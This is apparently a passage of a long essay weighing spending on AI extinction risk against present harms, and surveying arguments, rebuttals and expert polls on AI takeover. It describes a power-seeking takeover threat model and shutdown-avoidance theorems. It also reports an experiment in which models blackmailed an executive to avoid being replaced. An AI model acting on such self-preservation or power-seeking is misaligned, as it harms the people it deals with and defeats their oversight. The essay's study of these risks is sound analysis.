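The full version adds diminishing returns. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, the danger arrives after ten years, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. In 65% of the runs it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year, and in 33% it was best to spend nothing. These runs put no weight on future generations. When he counted one future generation the size of today's population, the share of runs in which it was worth spending at least 1% rose to 84%.

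However, the March 2025 draft appears to count the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. In the baseline case, spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. The cost exceeds the benefit, yet the draft's figure of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to more than one and a half years' GDP. With all ten years of costs included, the 1.8% falls to about 0.2%, and the baseline case justifies no spending.

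A higher risk would change this. If the risk were 5%, closer to the survey answers from AI researchers that Jones cites, a year's GDP would buy a cut of 1.25 percentage points, worth $125,000 a person. So the $100,000 figure is sound, but the claim that most scenarios justify 1% of GDP a year is much weaker than it looks. Jones (2025) has since made a more modest proposal in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a talk to the Public Affairs Council, saying it is easy to justify spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of American GDP.

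Chevalier used asteroid defence to estimate how much Americans pay to avoid extinction. She put the total cost of the US asteroid-deflection programme at a generous $3 billion and guessed that it had halved the risk. Those figures imply that the government valued each American life at about $0.75 million, compared with the $7.5 million that Jones would use over the same ten years. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of Americans thought NASA should not defend against asteroids, so the low spending is not a sign of opposition. People may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or they may find it hard to judge very small probabilities, in which case the low spending reflects a mistake rather than what they value.

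### Ten thousand lives or 0.003 points

The same prices let us compare work to prevent extinction with work on present harms. The United States has about 340 million people. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.9%, saves an expected 340,000 American lives, worth $3.4 trillion.

Suppose that a programme to enforce safety rules for medical AI is certain to save 10,000 lives. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $100 billion, the amount Jones proposed to spend on catastrophic risk. To match that, a programme against extinction has to save 10,000 expected lives out of 340 million, which means cutting the risk by about 0.003 percentage points, or 1 chance in 34,000. If the risk starts at 1%, the programme would have to remove only about a three-hundredth of it. The necessary cut is even smaller if people in other countries count equally, because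 preventing extinction would protect 8 billion people.

The arithmetic is correct, but the example assumes that the medical programme is certain to work. Suppose the best available programme against extinction has a 1-in-100 chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 points and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected cut is then 0.001 points, or 3,400 lives, which makes the medical programme almost three times as good. Or suppose it has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 points and a 40% chance of raising it by 0.015 points. Its expected benefit is then zero, however terrible extinction would be.

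A programme to reduce AI risk could realistically backfire. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, a forum post about Jones's paper, asked how much risk each dollar would remove and noted that many people who work on reducing AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. For example, a new testing method might reveal a dangerous model before its release, but it might also reassure a company enough to build a more dangerous one.

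In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make the most detailed attempt to estimate the effect of spending. They propose a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect it to cut the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as at least 5 billion deaths, by 0.1 percentage points or more. To support this, they ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about our own, and say the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

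They call this a low bar, and it may be, but it is a judgement, not a measurement. It is also weak evidence about AI in particular, because AI safety research and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package. Far more goes to pandemic defences such as vaccines and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens.

A programme can work even if nobody can prove that it does. Nobody can run a controlled trial of whether AI regulation prevents extinction, so a government that insisted on demonstrated results would always choose the medical programme, even if the risk of extinction were 50%. A government can reasonably ask for evidence about smaller steps, such as whether a test catches models that researchers have deliberately trained to hide what they are doing. If even these steps are supported only by guesses, the government should choose the medical programme, which is certain to save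 10,000 lives.

The total importance of a problem is also a poor guide to how much good the next dollar spent on it will do. Shulman and Thornley give the example of an engineered pathogen that has a 10% chance of escaping and infecting many people, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Whichever is done first cuts the overall risk by half a percentage point, but the other then cuts it by only a quarter of a point, even though it is just as effective.

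Diminishing returns can favour work on preventing extinction while few people are doing it. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, based on an estimate for 2020. If the best projects still lack money, another $1 million may achieve more there than in a large, established programme. The advantage shrinks as the best projects get funded. The same applies to a neglected present harm, where one more investigator might uncover a fault that affects thousands of patients.

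### What the gamble might buy

These comparisons assume that a government can pay for safety without affecting AI development. The economist Joshua Gans thinks the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI's progress dramatically, but he doesn't expect this to happen, because AI is too valuable. His view leaves out the technical safety research that Shulman and Thornley want to fund. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* makes the milder point that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development. If so, the comparisons should also count any benefits of AI that people give up or have to wait for.

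In an earlier paper on that trade-off, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. How long people should run it depends almost entirely on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

Suppose running the AI carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are, which economists call logarithmic utility, it is best to run the AI for 40 years. Consumption becomes 55 times as high, and there is a 1-in-3 chance that everyone dies along the way. If each doubling adds only half as much wellbeing as the last, people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of about 4%. Consuming more would then improve their lives too little to justify the added risk of death.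 If the risk is 2% a year, people should not run the AI at all, even under logarithmic utility.

A second version of Jones's model has a single gamble at the start. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting under different assumptions.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
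| Faster | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column is surprising because even people who care little about more consumption would accept an extinction risk of more than 1 in 4 if a successful AI halved the normal death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. To an individual, dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are both deaths, so a large enough fall in the risk of one can make up for a rise in the risk of the other. Jones notes that many people would regard a 10% chance of extinction as worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, but his model treats the two as equal.

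Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses similar reasoning to argue for speed. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Counting only people who already exist, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best strategy is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

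Bostrom and Jones both show that people can take extinction seriously without having to favor slowing down. But their results depend on AI delivering enormous medical gains, which is as speculative as the catastrophe. They also depend on how much safer AI would become if people waited. If a few years of safety work would make the same AI much less dangerous, people could get its benefits later at less risk, and Jones accepts that delay may then be best. Those who will die in the meantime lose the most from waiting, and Bostrom's calculation does not count the people who would be born after them.

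### Future generations

Longtermism is the view that people should be particularly concerned with how the distant future goes. Its strong form holds that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. If a hundred future people would live for every person alive today, and their lives count equally, then a programme certain to save 10,000 lives is no better than a cut in extinction risk of 0.00003 percentage points. With a million future people for each living one, almost any present harm is negligible by comparison. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) criticises longtermism for making misinformation and threats to privacy seem trivial.

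Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley share much of the longtermists' concern for the future, but they don't want governments to act on the strong form of the longtermist argument. Many citizens reject its premise. It would also justify extreme sacrifices by the living for tiny reductions in risk. A democratic government that cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies, for example, would soon lose its voters' support.

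They argue instead that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people would give each American at least a five-in-nine chance of dying. Cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would therefore save about 181,500 expected American lives. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting the benefit by 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the $400 billion cost of their package. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Someone who cares only about Americans alive today should therefore still want the package, provided that it cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

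Longtermism would mainly add spending of two kinds. The first is spending on AI and pandemics beyond what cost-benefit analysis supports. Shulman and Thornley expect this to achieve little, since a government would already have funded the best projects. The second is spending for the sake of people who do not yet exist, such as on well-stocked refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject refuges because they would save hardly any of the people alive today. But citizens may be willing to pay for them out of moral conviction, as they do for wilderness they will never visit. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

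Governments can therefore do without longtermism as long as the most effective safety measures are fairly cheap, as Shulman and Thornley believe they are. If Gans is right and only a long, costly slowdown would work, a cost-benefit analysis that counted only living people might reject the slowdown, while a longtermist would insist on it. The value of a statistical life also leaves out any catastrophe that doesn't kill people. Lashkari gives the example of a permanent concentration of political and economic power, which this method would not price even if it ended humanity's control over its own future.

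Concern for the future does not always favour caution either. In the version of Jones's earlier model with unlimited consumption, putting more weight on future generations lowers the acceptable risk of extinction. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would enjoy longer lives. That result seems a better reason to doubt the model than to take the risk.

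### Pascal's mugging

Critics often complain that anyone could exploit such reasoning by inventing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a mugger without a weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth more than the money. By the same logic, Price's rule might forbid every new technology about which somebody could tell a frightening enough story.

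Price accepts that this objection is reasonable. He answers that people should rely on experts to say which dangers deserve attention, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Shulman and Thornley estimate that Americans have about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster over the next decade, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident. People accept seat belts as a sensible precaution against the smaller risk, so a 1% risk is too large to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging.

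But even if a disaster has a 5% chance of happening, the chance that a particular programme will prevent it could be one in a billion. Cutting the risk by 0.003 percentage points, or 1 chance in 34,000, is a small change, but fairly close to the 1-in-10,000 changes that economists use to value safety rules. By contrast, a donor who gives $100 to safety research because it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving trillions of future people is in much the same position as Pascal.

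Lashkari suggests that governments might also treat an unknown probability differently from a known one. When the probability is unknown, they could choose the policy with the best result under the worst plausible estimate of the risk. This would give extinction more weight, but it would also give more influence to whoever produced the most alarming estimate, so governments would need a way to decide which estimates are plausible.

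### Who bears the harm

Adding up expected lives also hides who would lose them. Present harms fall disproportionately on people with little say in how companies build AI or governments regulate it, many of them in poorer countries. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that rules and systems designed in Europe, the United States and China will increasingly govern life in the global South without drawing on the knowledge or values of people there. They want a global agreement on AI that gives those people a real voice. Their argument is conceptual and does not measure the harms, but they identify a loss that a count of deaths would not include.

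The usual values of a statistical life make this unfairness worse, because they depend on what people can afford to pay and so are lower in poorer places. Chevalier notes that European estimates are about half the American ones, and the same method would give far lower figures for most of Africa. Spending according to these values would protect rich people first. Governments could instead use one value for everybody, or give extra weight to harms that fall on people who are already badly off. If they counted each of the 10,000 lives in the medical programme three times, the cut needed to match the programme would rise from 0.003 to about 0.009 points. Doubts about whether safety programmes work change the comparison much more than this weighting does.

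Extinction would be unfair in the same way. A farmer in Malawi has as little influence over how an American company trains its most powerful model as over how its chatbot treats African languages, and a catastrophe would kill the farmer too. Poorer people might also accept more risk in exchange for economic growth, since they gain more from growth in Jones's earlier model. A rich country makes that choice for them whether it speeds AI up or slows it down for everyone's safety.

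The fairness complaint is stronger as a claim about duties than as a correction to the expected-value calculations. A company that sells a hospital dangerous software owes compensation to the patients it injures, even if the money could save more expected lives elsewhere. Courts still hold a negligent driver liable if the driver gave the compensation money to cancer research. Some work on present harms is therefore obligatory even for people who rank preventing extinction first, but the duty to compensate patients doesn't determine how a government should spend money it doesn't already owe to anyone.

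## How likely extinction is: arguments and expert surveys

Any estimate of how much it is worth paying to prevent extinction has to start with how likely extinction is. There are no past cases from which to calculate this. People either reason about how AI could kill or permanently disempower everyone, or they ask experts, who have to rely on the same kind of reasoning.

The usual argument has four steps:

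1. AI systems surpass people in general ability, including the ability to plan and act in the world.
2. Some of these systems have goals that differ from what people want.
3. Power is useful for almost any goal, so these systems try to take it from people.
4. People fail to notice in time, or cannot stop them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith split this argument into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true. His numbers for a catastrophe by 2070 were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. A year later he had raised his total to more than 10%. The result depends heavily on the least certain premises. Changing both 40% figures to 80%, for example, would raise the original estimate from about 5% to about 21%.

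One of those 40% figures was for the claim that AI systems with the right goals are much harder to build than systems that merely look good enough to use. The other was for the claim that the problem would grow until humanity lost all its power. The multiplication covers only this route to catastrophe. It leaves out gradual disempowerment, for example, which does not require any system to seek power.

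### Whether AI will surpass people

In some fields the first step is already happening. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months of 2026, during a wave of AI results. That was more than djbinder counted for 1992 through 2025 combined.

Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Researchers had leading AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. If this gap lasts, AI could be far better than people at proofs and code but still be poor at the long, messy projects needed to take over a society.

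Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea. In their view, intelligence is not a single scale on which a machine could be far above us. They think what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, which people also gain from better tools. They also think that chance limits performance in many areas and that trained humans are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and both predictions can be tested.

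The main reply comes from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, grants that nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but argues that Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew and that anyone who ignored this would make bad predictions about both. It also argues that people keep mistaking the best performance so far for the limit. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed to be the best forecasters. Later research found a small group of "superforecasters" who did better, and teams of them did better still.

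This shows that there is no reason to put the limit exactly at the human level, but not that the limit is far above us in fields where chance matters a lot. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting was a well-chosen example. The two predictions also have no deadline, so AI could prove them wrong, but nothing could ever confirm them.

### From wrong goals to a bid for power

Plenty of evidence shows that AI systems can learn goals their makers did not intend. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, which was supposed to open chests with keys, learned to value the keys as well. When there were many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

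The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts these examples but thinks they are much too weak to support the conclusion. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have a wrong goal, but it would not destroy anyone. The argument works only if some systems care so little about people, or so much about something else, that they would be willing to disempower humanity. Thorstad points out that most of the worst examples involve very simple systems. Modern language models understand a good deal about morality. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave the obvious moral reasons.

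GPT-4o's answer shows that a model can recognise a terrible plan when somebody describes it. It is weaker evidence about what a far more capable agent would do during months of unsupervised work, when no question makes the moral problem so clear. Still, the answer counts against the older worry that a machine would follow a badly worded instruction literally because it could not understand what people meant.

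Thorstad's main target is the third step. Philosophers call the idea behind it instrumental convergence: some things, such as money and staying alive, help with so many different goals that agents with different goals will all want them. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- power would help many agents achieve their goals
- many agents would therefore pursue power
- many agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

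The first claim is easy to accept, but the others do not follow from it. Thorstad could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he knew he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world, and most people would not want to even if they had a chance of succeeding.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will seek power. The best-known proof, from 2021, is by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues. For example, suppose an agent can let people shut it down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among nine others. Each state has a different reward, assigned at random. If the agent cares about the long run, it will want to end up in the state with the highest reward. Nine times out of ten, it can reach that state only by staying on. Turner's theorems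 show that, in a large class of problems, an agent does better under most arrangements of the rewards by keeping more options open.

Thorstad objects that the theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown, which an agent could do without wanting to disempower anyone. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a closed network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. If Dreamland had 90 states and staying awake still led to nine, the same reasoning would predict that most agents choose Dreamland, which would give engineers an easy fix. Perhaps a clever agent would instead see that 90 ways of counting sheep are no better than one, but then we can't infer much from the number of states about what agents will do.

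His last objection is that AI systems don't acquire goals at random in training. Most people would rather help an old woman cross the road than harm her, even though there are many more ways to harm her, because their upbringing gave them those values. Training that is far from perfect could still do the same for an AI system.

These are good objections to the theorems, but Thorstad may be asking for more than the argument needs. He wants proof that a "wide range" of intelligent agents would pursue catastrophic power, while Carlsmith's corresponding premise is only that some of the badly aligned systems would seek power over people. If companies run millions of copies of many different systems, a few that seek power could be enough to cause a catastrophe, if they were capable enough and the others did not stop them.

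There is also some experimental evidence for the third step. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic (2025) gave models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. The models learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many tried to blackmail him. This shows that models can act against people to protect themselves without anyone telling them to. However, the researchers had designed the scenario so that blackmail was the obvious way to avoid being replaced, and blackmailing one executive is a much smaller act than taking over a country.

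Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish the strong claim, so governments that worry about extinction should have better arguments. He does not claim to have shown that the risk is close to zero. Someone who accepts Price's rule about very bad outcomes would object that Thorstad puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

### Whether people would have time to stop it

Narayanan and Kapoor argue most strongly against the last step. They divide technological progress into invention, when researchers develop new methods; innovation, when companies build products with them; and adoption, when people and organisations start to use the products. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. *A guide to understanding AI as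 normal technology*, published a few months later, says "AI as Technology" would have been a better title but would not have signalled their disagreement with the superintelligence view.

A review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting crime or child abuse, found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly for safety reasons. For example, a tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Even a popular product can have a small effect at first. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours.

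If adoption is this slow in the areas where mistakes matter most, people have time to find problems and fix them with ordinary safeguards. Operators can audit a system before using it, monitor it while it runs and give it no more access than it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor also want society to become more resilient, so that failures do less damage. They argue that drastic measures for controlling a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

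The AI Futures Project replies that the least cautious users will set the pace. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok, which Elon Musk's company had built into his social network, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, and afterwards millions of people went on asking it factual questions. While hospitals hesitated over sepsis tools, 76% of doctors who responded to a survey were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is like earlier technologies, because effects can be gradual at first and then stop being gradual.

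The most important early adopters in the *AI 2027* scenario are the AI companies themselves, followed by governments and armed forces. This seems to be the strongest reply, because slow adoption by hospitals and banks gives little protection against a danger that starts inside a company using its newest model to build the next one. Such a company doesn't have to wait for a medical regulator, and the doubled pace of improvement that METR estimated at Anthropic came mostly from this kind of use.

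The two sides also have different opponents in mind. Filters and passwords work well against ordinary criminals, who usually look for an easier victim, but not against a national intelligence service that wants one person's data and has almost unlimited resources. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligence to be more like the intelligence service, so it puts its hopes in building systems that do not want to attack us. Both sides accept that Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards could still be very useful against the weaker systems that come first.

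### A risk that nobody has observed

Some critics say that the whole scenario, not just one step in it, lacks empirical support. They are right that no AI system has ever taken power from a society. But that would also be true on the day before the first takeover, so people have to judge the risk from the evidence for each step.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful version of the complaint. They call a risk speculative if we don't know whether it is zero and further research could tell us. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then ruled out an impact. The risk of nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because no measurement taken now could rule it out. They think catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system's wrong goals lead to disaster, is by far the most speculative of the risks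 they discuss. They also object to basing policy on estimates of its probability, because there are no similar past events to count and nobody has a precise model.

The AI Futures Project doubts that nuclear war is so different. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 between 16% and 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about a person's yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The AI Futures Project also compares the complaint with early reactions to Covid-19. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described people who extrapolated from the growth in cases, and others who thought, wrongly as it turned out, that the worst outcomes were unlikely because the world rarely changes that quickly.

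One pandemic doesn't prove much, because extrapolation has also produced many false alarms. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that research could settle whether the risk is zero, that is a good reason to fund the research without assuming in the meantime that the risk is zero.

The evidence also gets weaker as the argument goes on. Measured progress supports the first step. Many small failures support the second, though not the extreme version of it that Thorstad describes. Staged experiments give the third some support, while the fourth rests on judgements about companies, about governments, and about machines that do not exist yet. This is too little evidence to be confident either that AI will kill everyone or that it won't.

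### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025 the two teams published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which listed eleven points of agreement. Both teams accept that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within ten years. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether and when it will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could build it just by training ever larger models in a laboratory. They think it would need long experience in the real world, and they expect people to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

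Both teams agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people want, and they expect AI systems to keep having flaws that tests often miss. They conclude that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and never give current systems independent control over things like nuclear weapons or data centres. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. Both think that a secret, rapid jump in AI capabilities could be catastrophic.

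People can now start to check some of the essay's forecasts. Both teams thought AI might match or beat the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that was not yet finished. When the test came out in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

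Both teams also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, that forecast proved wrong within about a year. For example, a startup's AI research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The forecast could still hold for sciences that need slow experiments.

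The *AI 2027* team has had mixed results with its forecasts. Between April and November 2025, three members moved their median dates for strong AGI back by two to four years, to 2030, 2033 and 2035. When the team graded the scenario in February 2026, it found that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted speed. It had also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research when it wrote the scenario. Later in 2026, revenue at the leading AI companies overtook the scenario's forecast.

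These results show that AI's abilities have improved faster than even optimists about progress expected in late 2025, at least on tasks with checkable answers. They bear less on the main disagreement, because Narayanan and Kapoor always thought a system could score very well on a benchmark and still be hard to use in a real job.

### How the normal-technology view has changed

A year after the joint essay, Kapoor and Narayanan launched a research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. Their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sorts opinions about AI by whether people take seriously its power to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects. It places many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's harshest critics among those who see only the power, because both expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. The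 opposite group treats existing professions and institutions as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. STABL wants to take both the power and the obstacles seriously.

Kapoor and colleagues still hold much of their 2025 view. They expect the pace to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. Their main defence is resilience, with alignment as one part of a broad set of measures. They also doubt that we can learn much about open-ended work from benchmark results.

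Narayanan and Kapoor's attitude to AI self-improvement has changed more. In 2025 they wrote that the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's effects, and they expected automation to play a gradually larger role in AI research. Now they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and plan regular tests of whether AI can do AI research, partly to get early warnings. This fits their admission, before the joint essay, that their whole view would be more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself in this way.

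The two essays also discuss institutions differently. The original 2025 essay said that keeping control of AI would not require drastic policy interventions, while the new one says that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". The statements don't strictly contradict each other, since adapting to a technology takes more than controlling it. But a legislator who had read the original essay as permission to wait would find much less support for that in the new one.

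### Which premises divide the camps

*Why They Disagree* tries to measure whether people disagree about extinction because they have different values or because they expect different things to happen. It uses interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. Language models broke each guest's argument into premises, then compared optimists about extinction with pessimists. In 82% of 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions could not both be true. For these pairs, the models searched for the root of the disagreement, a premise that would still divide the two speakers if they settled everything else.

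| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises in these arguments |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 29% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 11% |
| Current facts | 19% | 39% |
| Values | 11% | 17% |

Guests often discussed current facts but seldom disagreed about them. Two-thirds of the root disagreements were about cause and effect or forecasts. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they expect AI to develop differently. LeCun expects gradual progress and thinks good AI systems will protect people from bad ones, as spam filters protect them from spam. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep changing themselves, and thinks a safety failure on this scale would leave no second chance.

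LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree mostly about the last of the four steps. Other optimists dispute earlier steps. Ten speakers saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, and some said that evolution shaped human drives but humans design AI, so it lacks the drives that would lead it to harm people. The pessimists' most common scenario was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have no place for humans.

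In the debate about AI companions, people disagreed more about values and about what counts as a real relationship, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

The method relies on guests from one podcast, who are not a fair sample of experts, and on language models for most of the sorting. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they did not check the later classification of disagreements. Still, an earlier project in which opposing experts argued for months also found that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. That project produced little agreement, so disputes that evidence could in principle settle may not be settled soon.

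The study also provides little evidence about the priority claim, because it did not compare how much weight the speakers would give the same probability of extinction.

### What AI researchers say

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. The results of the 2024 survey came out in 2026. Scott Alexander reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that this survey covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major conferences, most of them academics without ties to a company. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral reporter, and he uses the survey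 to argue that companies did not invent the worry about extinction.

The question combines two outcomes, so a researcher who expected machines to rule over a living humanity would give the same answer as one who expected everyone to die. The question is therefore a reasonable measure of existential risk, but newspapers that report only "extinction" misdescribe it.

The 2023 survey gives a better idea of how widely opinions vary. It asked researchers "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing" this outcome. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version. The median was 5%, while the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. Newspapers reported that researchers thought there was a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputed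 this reading. Half the researchers gave 5% or less and many others gave several times as much, so it was misleading to attribute any single number to researchers as a group.

Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on small changes in the question. When the question covered only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI, the median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question, even though a catastrophe with one particular cause cannot be more likely than a catastrophe with any cause. Different people answered the two versions, so no one gave inconsistent answers, but a firmly held opinion should not depend so much on wording. The "more than half" reported in 2024 may also not be much of a rise, since one of the 2023 versions had already reached 51%.

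Only about 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. Worried people may have been more likely to respond, or less likely if they were tired of the subject, and it is hard to know which effect was larger. Even among respondents who were pessimistic on balance, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. More than half of all respondents thought that AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern, so worries about extinction and about other harms are both common among researchers.

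The results of newer surveys depend heavily on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The organisers had invited people partly because they already worried about such risks. The audience at a Harvard debate about AI gave an average of about 50% before the speakers began. They had chosen to attend, and their question was slightly different from the one in the 2023 survey.

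The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) surveyed national security professionals about their tolerance for risk. Most put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, supported the survey. The survey measured whether respondents found the risk acceptable, so two people could give the same answer with very different probabilities in mind.

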